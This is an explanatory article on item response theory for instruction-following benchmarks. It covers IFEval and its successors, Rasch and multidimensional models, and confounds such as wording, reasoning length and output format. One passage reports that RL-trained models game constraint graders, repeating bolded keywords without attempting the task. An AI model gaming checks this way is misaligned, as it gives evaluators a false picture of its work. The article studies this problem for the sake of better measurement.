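# Separating compliance ability from task difficulty in instruction-following evaluations with latent trait models

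## Instruction-following scores and item response theory

Instruction-following benchmarks test whether a language model answers a prompt in the form the prompt asks for. A typical prompt combines an underlying task, such as writing an itinerary, with one or more constraints, which are stated requirements that a grader can mark as met or not met, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a layout. The score is the share of constraints the model meets, or the share of prompts for which it meets every constraint. Developers report this score as a measure of how well a model follows instructions, but it can also rise because the tasks were easy or because the model's formatting habits happen to suit the grading program.

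Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from psychology and educational testing. It estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions from the same table of results. This makes it an obvious candidate for analyzing what an instruction-following score reflects, but the simplest IRT models only separate compliance ability from task difficulty, which is one of several parts of that analysis.

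### IFEval

Most conventions in this area come from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Human graders are slow and expensive, and model graders' mistakes end up in the score, so IFEval uses only constraints that a short deterministic program can check. Its 25 types of constraint include keyword counts, word or paragraph counts, JSON output, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas.

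The team attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and edited the results by hand, which left 541 prompts.

One prompt asks what happened while the Tang dynasty ruled China and requires the response to use "war" at least eight times and "peace" at least ten times. A program counts both words. A response with nine uses of "war" and seven of "peace" would meet the first constraint and fail the second. It would score one out of two on instruction-level accuracy, which is the percentage of individual constraints met. It would score zero on prompt-level accuracy, which is the percentage of prompts with every constraint met.

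Each of these has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the response as it stands. Loose scoring also checks the response with the markdown asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination. This makes eight versions including the original, and the constraint counts as met if any of them passes. Loose scoring keeps a model from failing because it put a required postscript in bold or opened with "Sure, here it is:". It also produces some false passes, since a response that exceeds its word limit may meet the limit once a line is removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Their two baseline models scored as follows.

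| Accuracy | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction-level strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

None of the four numbers depends on the quality of the answer. A reply passes if its word counts are right, even if it gets every Tang date wrong or consists only of "war" and "peace" typed ten times each. A careful history that uses "peace" nine times fails. Another IFEval prompt asks whether Pikachu is one of the Avengers and accepts any of three fixed sentences (yes, no or maybe) as the answer.

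Models can learn to exploit this. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning, using the results of such checks as the reward. In one output they print, a model given a problem about a flower shop's profits, along with several keyword, length and highlighting constraints, repeats the required keywords in bold and never attempts the problem. Another example is a model they trained from the Qwen2.5 7B base model with no other post-training, which scored 87.8 on IFEval but only 15.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The lack of other post-training explains much of the low GSM8K score.

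Task competence, the knowledge and reasoning a model needs for the underlying task, can affect an IFEval score only indirectly. One prompt requires 1,200 words on the differences between Sunni and Shi'a Muslims, and a model that knows little about the subject may struggle to reach that length. A model answering a difficult question may also use commas despite an instruction to avoid them. Measuring these effects requires experiments that vary the task while keeping the constraint fixed.

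### The ceiling, and a harder successor

The best models now score close to the maximum on IFEval. In November 2026, the highest score among the 151 models on the *IFEval* page of the leaderboard site LLM Reference was 96.8. Sarvam-105B-1711 scored 96.5 in prompt-level strict accuracy, which corresponds to failing about 19 of the 541 prompts. GPT-4 had scored 76.89 on the same measure. LFM3-1.7B scored 96.7, and its text model fits in about 1 GB at 4-bit precision, according to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026). The list mixes strict and loose scores, so gaps of a few tenths between neighbours mean very little.

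Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench as a harder successor to IFEval. It has 58 new constraint types, each with its own checking program, attached to 300 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, though *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) reports 294 prompts. One constraint requires a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences, and another requires a French word at every Nth position. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* now lists Grok 4.3 at 83.3% and both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. Small models score much lower. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*, Gemma 4 E4B scores 87.9 on IFEval and 39.2 on IFBench. Researchers still report the two benchmarks side by side, with strict accuracy at both levels, as in *Cross-Relational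 Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute gaps like this drop of almost 49 points to overfitting, with models having learned IFEval's 25 constraint types and little beyond them. They may well be right, but the gap alone cannot establish it, because they also picked constraints for being challenging, and difficulty varies widely between constraints. Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, moved IFEval-style constraints into the arguments that models pass to software tools. Skripko dropped the all-uppercase and all-lowercase constraints because they were too easy, with accuracy of 90 to 100%. Among the remaining types, Claude Opus 4.1 met a title format every time and a spacing pattern 8% of the time. Comparing averages over different sets of constraints therefore confounds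 a model's ability with the difficulty of the constraints, which is the problem item response theory addresses.

### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The data for an IRT analysis are a response matrix with one row per model and one column per item. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) write the entry for model $i$ and item $j$ as $Y_{ij}$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of a row is that model's ordinary accuracy.

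An item is one scored unit, which in IFEval can be either a whole prompt or a single constraint check. The matrix has 541 columns if the items are prompts and more if they are constraint checks. However, some constraint checks score the same response, which may violate the assumption in the models below that successes on different items are independent once ability is known.

The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability $\theta_i$ and each item a difficulty $\beta_j$:

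$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A model's chance of success on an item depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. Ability is a latent trait, so the analyst can't observe it directly and infers it from the pattern of successes.

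The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $a_j > 0$ for each item, which sets how sharply the chance of success climbs with ability:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

With a discrimination of 2, the same model has an 88% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on an item of difficulty 2. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so success or failure provides less information about ability.

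### Why a Rasch fit leaves the ranking alone

Under the Rasch model the raw score $S_i = \sum_j Y_{ij}$, the number of items passed, is a sufficient statistic for ability: once the score is known, which particular items the model passed adds nothing. Truong and Koyejo prove this from the likelihood of a row of the matrix, which is

$$\frac{\exp(\theta_i S_i)\,\exp\left(-\sum_j Y_{ij}\beta_j\right)}{\prod_j \left(1+\exp(\theta_i-\beta_j)\right)}$$

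The responses and the ability meet only in the term $\theta_i S_i$. To find the most likely ability, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to $\theta_i$ and set the result to zero:

$$S_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

The estimate is the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. Every term on the right grows with $\theta_i$, so a higher raw score always yields a higher ability. When all models answer the same items, the right-hand side is the same function for all of them, so their abilities have the same order as their raw scores, whatever the item difficulties. A developer who fits a Rasch model to a complete IFEval matrix therefore gets the same ranking as the leaderboard, but a given difference in raw score corresponds to a larger difference in ability near the top and bottom.

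An example shows this with three items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1. In the two-parameter column, their discriminations are 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Model | Item A (−1) | Item B (0) | Item C (1) | Raw score | Rasch ability | Two-parameter ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.92 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.80 | −1.18 |

Y and Z tie under the Rasch model, though Y passed the hardest item and Z the easiest. The two-parameter model breaks the tie and moves Y above X, but only because it counts some items more than others. Its sufficient statistic is a weighted score, $\sum_j a_j Y_{ij}$, which is 1.5 for X, 2 for Y and 0.5 for Z. X, Y and Z still each get a single number, and the weights don't distinguish items that test constraints from items that test tasks.

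A model that passes every item has no finite ability estimate, because no finite ability makes the expected score equal to the maximum. Models that score just below the maximum have finite but imprecise estimates. Each item adds precision equal to its Fisher information. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for this, which reduces to $P(1-P)$ in the Rasch case. An item that a model passes half the time contributes 0.25, while one that it passes 96.5% of the time contributes about 0.034, less than a seventh as much. On a benchmark as saturated as IFEval, most items therefore provide almost no information about the differences between the best models.

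### Three things "separating" can mean

The Rasch model puts language models and test items on a common scale, which matters when models answer different items. Suppose one model passes 80% of a set of items that all have difficulty −1, and another passes 60% of a set with difficulty 1. Their estimated abilities are about 0.39 and 1.41, so the second model has the higher estimated ability despite its lower accuracy. To place the difficulties of both sets on one scale, the sets must share some items or some models must answer both. An analyst can then ask how much of the drop in scores from IFEval to IFBench comes from harder items.

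Fitting a latent trait model does not establish what its scale measures, however. Truong and Koyejo adopt the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's definition of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A well-fitting $\theta$ from an IFEval matrix could be compliance ability, meaning whatever makes a model more likely to meet constraints at a given level of task competence. It could equally be a mix of compliance ability, general competence and a formatting style that suits the checks.

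A researcher may instead want to split each item's difficulty into a task part and a constraint part. Suppose an easy task or a light constraint contributes −0.5, and a hard task or a heavy constraint contributes 0.5. An easy task with a heavy constraint and a hard task with a light constraint then both have difficulty 0. The Rasch model assigns them the same $\beta$ and does not distinguish them. To split the difficulty, the researcher has to add to the model which task and constraint each item contains, and needs data in which the same constraints appear on different tasks.

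Test design can help separate compliance from task difficulty. In a second version of IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues give the model a finished answer to the task and ask it only to rewrite the answer to meet the constraint. After training on single-turn prompts, their version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on the ordinary IFBench and 71.7 on the rewriting version. The model they trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base scored lower on the rewriting version, at 50.0 compared with 55.8 on the ordinary one. Rewriting under a constraint is itself a task, so the difference between the two scores is not a clean measure of the difficulty the original task added.

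In its most ambitious sense, separating compliance from difficulty means giving each model two abilities, one for constraints and one for tasks. If items A and B in the three-item example pair simple tasks with fiddly constraints, while C pairs a hard task with a light constraint, then Y's row looks like that of a model that is good at tasks but poor at following constraints. Z's row looks like that of a model weaker at tasks but better at following constraints. The Rasch model gives both an ability of −0.80 and treats the difference between their rows as chance. Splitting the difficulties would not help, because the items are the same for both models. Representing the difference between Y and Z requires a statistical model with at least two latent traits.

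Training can improve a model's compliance with constraints while lowering the general quality of its answers. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on constraint checks, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints deleted, so that only the task counted. The responses from before the training got higher ratings. A single ability parameter fitted to both kinds of result would average the gain and the loss.

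## How task difficulty, knowledge and output format affect compliance

A confound is anything other than compliance ability that affects a compliance score. Task difficulty is a confound if a model breaks the same word limit more often on a hard question than on an easy one. Missing knowledge is another, because meeting some constraints requires factual knowledge. Scores also depend on the constraint's wording, on whether the model reasons before it answers, and on the program that reads the answer.

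Researchers have tested these effects by changing the prompt or the settings and comparing scores. Not all of these comparisons hold everything else fixed, so some of the score differences may have other explanations.

### Compliance on harder problems

The main evidence on task difficulty comes from MathIF, a benchmark that Fu, Gu and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025). It has 420 math problems with IFEval-style constraints, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. The problems come from five sources, from the school exercises of GSM8K to AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Each source is split equally into problems with one, two and three constraints.

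Fu and colleagues ran 23 reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the response met every constraint, averaged over all 23 models and for three of them individually.

| Source | Average of 23 models | Qwen3-32B | OlympicCoder-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.5 | 73.3 | 36.7 | 15.6 |
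| Minerva | 31.6 | 52.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 |
| MATH-500 | 25.3 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 14.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.2 | 26.7 | 31.1 | 14.4 |
| AIME | 16.7 | 18.3 | 38.3 | 18.3 |

On average, models comply less than half as often on AIME as on GSM8K, and Qwen3-32B complies a quarter as often. The exceptions are OlympicCoder-32B, which complies about equally often on both, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which complies so rarely that its rate could not fall much.

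The Minerva results also don't fit the idea that difficulty determines compliance. The 23 models comply almost twice as often on Minerva as on AIME, but Minerva is no easier for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which solved 23.2% of the Minerva problems and 28.3% of those from AIME 2024 in ordinary math tests.

Each problem comes with only one set of constraints, so the rows compare different problems and possibly different mixes of constraints. Some constraints are also harder to follow on some tasks, whatever the model. For example, a 500-word limit is harder to meet in an olympiad solution than in a school exercise. *SciMIF* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a correct physics solution that breaks an all-lowercase rule because it uses the standard symbols R, E, B and L.

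Longer reasoning probably explains part of the fall. Fu and colleagues sorted the responses of three models by reasoning length and found that compliance was lower where the reasoning was longer. Harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers then varied the length while keeping the problems and constraints the same. On GSM8K problems, they inserted the word "Wait" whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its reasoning, which made it continue. The share of constraints it met fell steadily as the number of insertions rose from two to eight.

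Repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised the share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B met every constraint from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered the share of problems it solved from 70.0% to 63.8%. This suggests that models comply less on hard problems partly because so much text separates the constraint from the answer.

A limit on response length may add to the effect. Fu and colleagues cut off every response at 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A model that is still reasoning at that point never reaches its answer and can fail a constraint on the closing phrase for that reason alone. This is likely to happen more often on AIME than on GSM8K.

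Compliance can also fall when the tasks stay about equally hard. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 334 university-level science problems with constraints such as stating the assumptions or giving units for each variable. GPT-5.2 met all constraints on 55.2% of problems with two constraints, 29.9% with three, 14.6% with four and 5.9% with five. Correctness stayed comparatively stable, so harder science problems are unlikely to explain the fall.

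Part of this fall is expected because a model has to meet every constraint at once. If it had a 74% chance of meeting each constraint and the chances were independent, it would meet both constraints on 55% of two-constraint problems and all five on 22% of five-constraint problems. GPT-5.2's 5.9% is well below that 22%.

However, few problems have five constraints, and those that do may include harder ones. GPT-5.2 passes 94.1% of SciIF's constraints on experimental methods but only 32.7% of those on the range in which a formula applies. The mix of constraints also matters in MathIF, where Qwen3-14B met 60.7% of individual constraints on prompts with two constraints and 76.9% on prompts with three.

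### How constraints affect task success

Constraints can also make a model worse at the task itself. Shen and colleagues took questions from existing science benchmarks and added constraints that leave the correct answer unchanged. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B were more accurate on the original questions in most of the five disciplines.

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out tasks or constraints beyond the model's ability as the cause of such a drop. They keep only the tasks a model solves. From each correct answer they derive five constraints that the answer already meets, one each on length, keywords, style, method and structure. They add these constraints to the prompt and run the model again. SustainScore is the percentage of these tasks the model still solves.

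Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.7 on math and 85.0 on questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini scored 50.8 on programming. In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs three people had while meeting constraints that included writing at least 18 sentences. It worked out the three numbers correctly but then wrote 40 + 36 + 46 = 86 instead of 122.

Each model has already produced an answer that solves the task and meets the constraints, but a score below 100 can be attributed entirely to the constraints only if the model would score 100 again without them. Qi and colleagues tested this on math by padding each original prompt to the length of the constrained one while keeping its meaning. They call the resulting drop negligible, but for most of the six models it is a large part of the total drop.

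| Model | Padded prompt, no constraints | Prompt with constraints | Share of the loss that appears without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92.7 | 86.5 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.6 | 87.2 | 58% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 93.2 | 90.3 | 70% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 52% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score falls from 100 to 92.7 when the prompt is only made longer and to 86.5 when it includes constraints, so about half of the loss is unrelated to constraints. The score starts at 100 because Qi and colleagues discarded every task the model got wrong.

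Selecting tasks that a model has solved once produces a drop like this even if padding does no harm. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a model solves 60 under any wording, 20 under no wording, and each of the other 20 under half of all possible wordings. With the original wording it solves 60 + 10 = 70, and these 70 become the test set.

When the problems are reworded, the model again solves the 60 it can solve reliably, but only about five of the ten it had solved by luck. It therefore scores 65 out of 70, or 92.9%, on the problems it solved the first time. It also solves about five of the problems it had failed, so its accuracy over all 100 is still 70%. SustainScore doesn't count these gains because it never retests the failed problems.

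More generally, let $q$ be the share of wordings under which the model solves a given problem. If the two wordings are independent draws, the expected score on the second, among problems solved on the first, is

$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]} = E[q] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{E[q]}$$

If problems are selected because a model solved them once, the expected share it solves again is below 1 unless it solves each problem either always or never. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Qi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same output each time it receives the same prompt. This removes most of the luck between runs of one prompt, but the selection still favors problems whose original wording happened to suit the model.

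Padding may do some harm as well, and only a retest of the failed problems could separate the two. Either way, the padded prompt is a fairer baseline than 100. Relative to that baseline, the constraints lower scores by between 2.9 points (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) and 8.0 points (GLM-Z1-32B). The true drop could be larger, since the constraint on method describes how a correct solution works and may serve as a hint, or smaller, since some failures are correct answers that the grading program rejected for their format.

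MathIF avoids the selection problem because Fu and colleagues scored all 420 problems both with and without constraints. With constraints, 21 of the 23 models solved fewer problems, and average accuracy fell from 59.5% to 50.2%. The drop was small for Qwen3-32B (72.6% to 70.0%) and large for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (52.9% to 31.7%). These constraints are more intrusive than those used for SustainScore because they include answering entirely in capital letters or in another language. The MathIF results are better evidence that constraints reduce task success, although the grading program may also have failed to recognize some correct answers because of their unusual layout.

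These effects can raise or lower the correlation between correctness and compliance. Hard questions can raise it by reducing both, while a focus on one may lower it by making a model do worse on the other. Shen and colleagues measured the net result for six models with the phi coefficient, which is 1 if a model complies on exactly the questions it answers correctly and 0 if the two are unrelated. It ranged from 0.008 for Grok-4-Fast to 0.207 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

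Correctness therefore poorly predicts whether a given response complies. But phi is calculated across questions answered by the same model, so it does not show whether models that are better at science are also better at meeting constraints. That correlation across models is the one that matters for a statistical model with two abilities.

### Constraints that need domain knowledge

Most of IFEval's constraints require no knowledge beyond ordinary language. Constraints in science can require much more. One type of constraint in SciMIF requires the model to write down a molecule with a specified number of functional groups, which are small clusters of atoms that determine how a molecule reacts. Shen and colleagues check such answers with chemistry software. Without knowledge of which atoms make up these groups, a model can meet this constraint only by luck, however well it follows instructions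 in general.

Failures on such constraints therefore reflect both compliance ability and task competence. In SciMIF, GPT-5.2 met 72.7% of the chemistry constraints and 93.7% of the physics ones. The physics constraints mostly concern units, the use of a given law and step-by-step working, which a competent solution often includes anyway.

A model can have more trouble with output format than with scientific knowledge. GPT-5.2 met 88.7% of the scientific constraints overall but only 74.7% of the general ones, such as JSON output or a set number of decimal places. Its lowest rate was 51.3%, for writing entirely in capitals or entirely in lowercase.

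It can also be hard to tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or just didn't write it down. SciIF's constraint on the range of a formula requires the response to name the approximation it uses, say when it holds and describe what goes wrong outside that range. For the standard pendulum formula, the response would have to say that it holds for small swings and that the true period is longer for large ones. SciIF's graders fail any response that omits this, even if the solution is correct.

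Testing the model's knowledge of the facts separately would help. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, recommends this whenever a benchmark requires knowledge that it isn't meant to measure. For the molecule constraint, a researcher could ask the model to count the functional groups in finished molecules. A model that counts them correctly but writes molecules with the wrong number has a different problem from one that can't recognize the group.

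### Different wordings of the same constraint

A constraint's difficulty depends on its wording as well as on the rule. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, wrote 100 short factual tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They changed only the sentence that states the length and kept the task, the length and the counting program fixed. Nine models answered each version three times.

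| Wording, where N is the required number | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

The last wording uses negation, but the third does almost as badly without it. The wordings also differ in length and in where the number appears, so the table doesn't isolate a single cause.

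Ambiguity alone does not explain the lower compliance either. Five human annotators all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words. In a test with eleven models, compliance under this wording was still 12.2 points lower than under the plain wording.

The effect of wording also depends on the constraint. Switching from a positive wording to an "avoid" wording lowered compliance from 77.4% to 44.3% when models had to use a keyword exactly once, but raised it from 13.1% to 20.6% when they had to produce strict JSON. No single wording is always harder, so an analyst can't correct for wording by subtracting a fixed amount.

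Zhan and colleagues found that rewording a constraint can change the order of models. When they replaced the plain wording with "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the pairs of models that had different scores under both wordings switched places. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Under both the Rasch model and the two-parameter model, a wording that only made the constraint harder would lower scores without changing the order.

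Some closely matched models would switch places by chance even between two runs of the same wording. Moves of four places are harder to explain by chance. They suggest that some models handle a particular wording better than others do, which a single ability parameter cannot represent. A benchmark with only one wording per constraint cannot detect this.

### Built-in thinking

Many models now let users turn extended reasoning on or off. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five sizes of Qwen3 with this thinking mode on and off. Each model's weights and the task prompts stayed the same, and the checks covered only the final answer.

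This is a cleaner test than comparing an ordinary model with one that has had further training in reasoning. Fu and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4% on IFEval, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of it further trained to reason, scored 78.7%. That gap could come from the training, from reasoning before answering, or from both.

With the weights fixed, thinking lowered prompt-level strict accuracy by only 0.55 to 3.52 points, but many more individual results changed. Across the five sizes, 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 76.0%, with 4.8% of prompts changing from fail to pass and 5.4% from pass to fail. Some of these changes might occur with any small alteration to the input, so the total is less informative than the pattern across constraint types.

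Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups. Thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on "planning" constraints, which require the model to keep track of the whole response, such as a word count or the first word of a given paragraph. It lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points on "precision" constraints, which a single slip can break, such as a ban on commas or an exact closing phrase. The pass rate on the remaining types did not change consistently.

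The grouping is partly circular, because it is based on how the same Qwen3 models had responded to thinking. For a more independent test, Senthil Kumar applied the same groups to four Hunyuan models from Tencent. Thinking raised their pass rates on planning constraints by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered them on precision constraints by 5.3 to 9.6 points, even though three of the four models improved on IFEval overall and the fourth stayed level. The direction of the effect therefore seems to hold in at least one other model family.

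Longer answers explain much of the harm from thinking. A longer answer has more places for a stray comma, and thinking made Qwen3's answers longer on average. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on precision constraints shrank from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3. This comparison kept at most 58% of the pairs and dropped those in which thinking had changed the length most, so it only roughly estimates the harm that length doesn't explain.

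An item response analysis should give a model separate rows in the response matrix for thinking on and thinking off. With a single ability dimension, the analysis would estimate almost the same ability for both Qwen3-14B rows, although the model fails different constraints in each mode.

### Format as the target and as a nuisance

Format is part of what IFEval measures, so a response should fail if it adds an introduction when the prompt requires the entire output to be JSON. In a math test, the required format only helps the grading program find the answer. For example, Qi and colleagues use school math problems that require the final answer to come last, after four hash signs. A response that reaches the right number but ends with an ordinary sentence may be marked wrong.

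A math test that accepts answers only in a required layout also measures compliance, because its score is the share of responses that are both correct and in that layout. Suppose model A solves 90% of the problems and uses the layout 80% of the time, while model B solves 75% and uses the layout 98% of the time. If the two kinds of failure are independent, A scores 72% and B scores 73.5%. Scoring with a program that could find the answer anywhere in the response would reverse the ranking and put A ahead by 15 points, with no change in either model's math ability.

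Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review require specific output formats, such as JSON, for at least some answers, and that 81.3% use exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Under exact matching, a correct answer with the wrong unit or an extra word can fail.

Adding constraints to a task increases the risk. In one programming example from Qi and colleagues, the prompt specifies a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", and an added constraint requires the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct code and met the new constraint, but it renamed the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting", so the response failed. SustainScore counts this as a failure to solve the task, although the model's error was ignoring the function name specified in the original prompt.

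On math, Qi and colleagues used a language model to identify failures in which the answer was right. Models that write out their reasoning often failed in this way, while models that answer directly were more prone to reasoning errors. The same drop in SustainScore can therefore have different causes in different models. Treating every drop as a loss of task competence will underrate models that lose points mainly on layout.

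Using a language model as judge instead of a fixed program doesn't remove the problem, because judges differ in how strict they are. Su and colleagues used two judge models for SciIF, which initially gave pass rates of 68.7% and 88.0%. After the team specified in the judges' instructions what counts as sufficient evidence, the rates were 79.1% and 81.4%. Before this change, compliance scores from the two judges would not have been comparable.

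Bean and colleagues advise developers to check the accuracy and bias of any program that extracts answers, and to test formatting skill separately from the task. They also suggest letting models try again. If a model gives the same answer in the correct format on the second attempt, its first failure was a formatting error.

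## Multidimensional item response models for constrained tasks

A multidimensional item response model gives each language model two or more latent traits. For constrained prompts, the natural pair is compliance ability, $\theta_C$, and task competence, $\theta_T$. The item response model must also specify how the two traits combine, and the choice of formula can change which of two language models is predicted to be more likely to succeed. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of this kind, usually without stating it.

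### Adding or multiplying the traits

Let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the same curve as in the Rasch model. The compensatory model, which Reckase published in its logistic form in 1985, adds the traits before applying the curve:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma(a_{jC}\,\theta_{iC} + a_{jT}\,\theta_{iT} - d_j)$$

The slopes $a_{jC}$ and $a_{jT}$ set how much item $j$ depends on each trait, and $d_j$ is a single difficulty for the whole item. A surplus of one trait makes up for a shortfall in the other. For a prompt that requires a correct answer in a set format, this implies that a model with enough formatting skill can pass the item even if it cannot solve the problem.

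The conjunctive or noncompensatory model, which goes back to Sympson's work in 1978, multiplies two probabilities instead:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(a_{jC}(\theta_{iC}-b_{jC})\big)\;\sigma\big(a_{jT}(\theta_{iT}-b_{jT})\big)$$

The first factor is the chance of meeting the constraint, and the second is the chance of getting the task right. Their product can't exceed the smaller factor, so the weaker trait limits the chance of success. Each item has two difficulties, $b_{jC}$ for the constraint and $b_{jT}$ for the task, whereas the compensatory model has only one, $d_j$.

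Suppose model A has compliance 2 and competence −1, while model B has 0.5 on both. All difficulties are 0 and all slopes are 1. The table shows each model's chances of success and how they change if training raises one trait by 1.

| Model | Compensatory | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| A with compliance raised to 3 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| A with competence raised to 0 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
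| B | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| B with either trait raised to 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

A and B tie under the compensatory model because each has traits that sum to 1. Under the conjunctive model, A has a 0.88 chance of meeting the constraint but only a 0.27 chance of solving the task, so its chance of doing both is 0.24. More training on constraints would barely help A, because even perfect compliance would only raise its success rate to 0.27.

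The right formula depends partly on what the grader marks. If an answer must be both correct and compliant to pass, the mark is conjunctive by definition. IFEval's checks ignore correctness, so it would make no sense to multiply by the probability of a correct answer. A compensatory model with a small slope on competence is closer to how those checks work, because competence can slightly raise the chance of passing without being required.

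### Telling the two models apart

It is surprisingly hard to tell which of the two models produced a set of test scores. In *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990) built a 20-item test under each model and matched the items so that average pass rates were the same. They calculated that telling the two distributions of total scores apart, with a 1% significance level and 95% power, would take 1,678 test takers from each model if the two abilities were uncorrelated and 15,311 from each if their correlation was 0.75. Few response matrices for language models have as many as 1,000 rows.

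Individual items provide only slightly more evidence. Spray and colleagues imagined an ideal observer who knows every parameter and guesses which model produced a response. This observer would be right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The choice still matters for models with uneven abilities. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) analyzes the effect of fitting a compensatory model to data from a conjunctive process. For test takers who are strong in one skill and weak in the other, the compensatory model underestimates both skills, especially the stronger one. It slightly overestimates the skills of those near the average.

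This error would make Model A look less compliant than it is. The compensatory model predicts that A will pass 73% of items like those in the example, but A passes only 24%, and the fit accounts for the extra failures by lowering A's estimated traits.

Better fit does not prove that a model is correct either, since in the simulations of *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* (2016), the compensatory model sometimes fitted best even though another model had produced the data. Conjunctive models are also harder to estimate accurately, as *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) points out.

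Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared conjunctive and compensatory item response models on data from language models. They ran Qwen, Gemma and Granite models on 1,040 planning problems under different reasoning settings, and treated each combination of model and setting as a separate test taker. A two-trait conjunctive model predicted held-out results with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for both a one-trait model and a two-trait compensatory model.

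However, their compensatory model fixes every slope at 1. The traits enter it only as a sum, which is a single number for each test taker, so it is a one-trait model with redundant parameters. A fair alternative would let the slopes vary, so that problems could differ in how much they depend on each trait. The comparison is therefore evidence for a second planning trait, but weak evidence that the two traits multiply.

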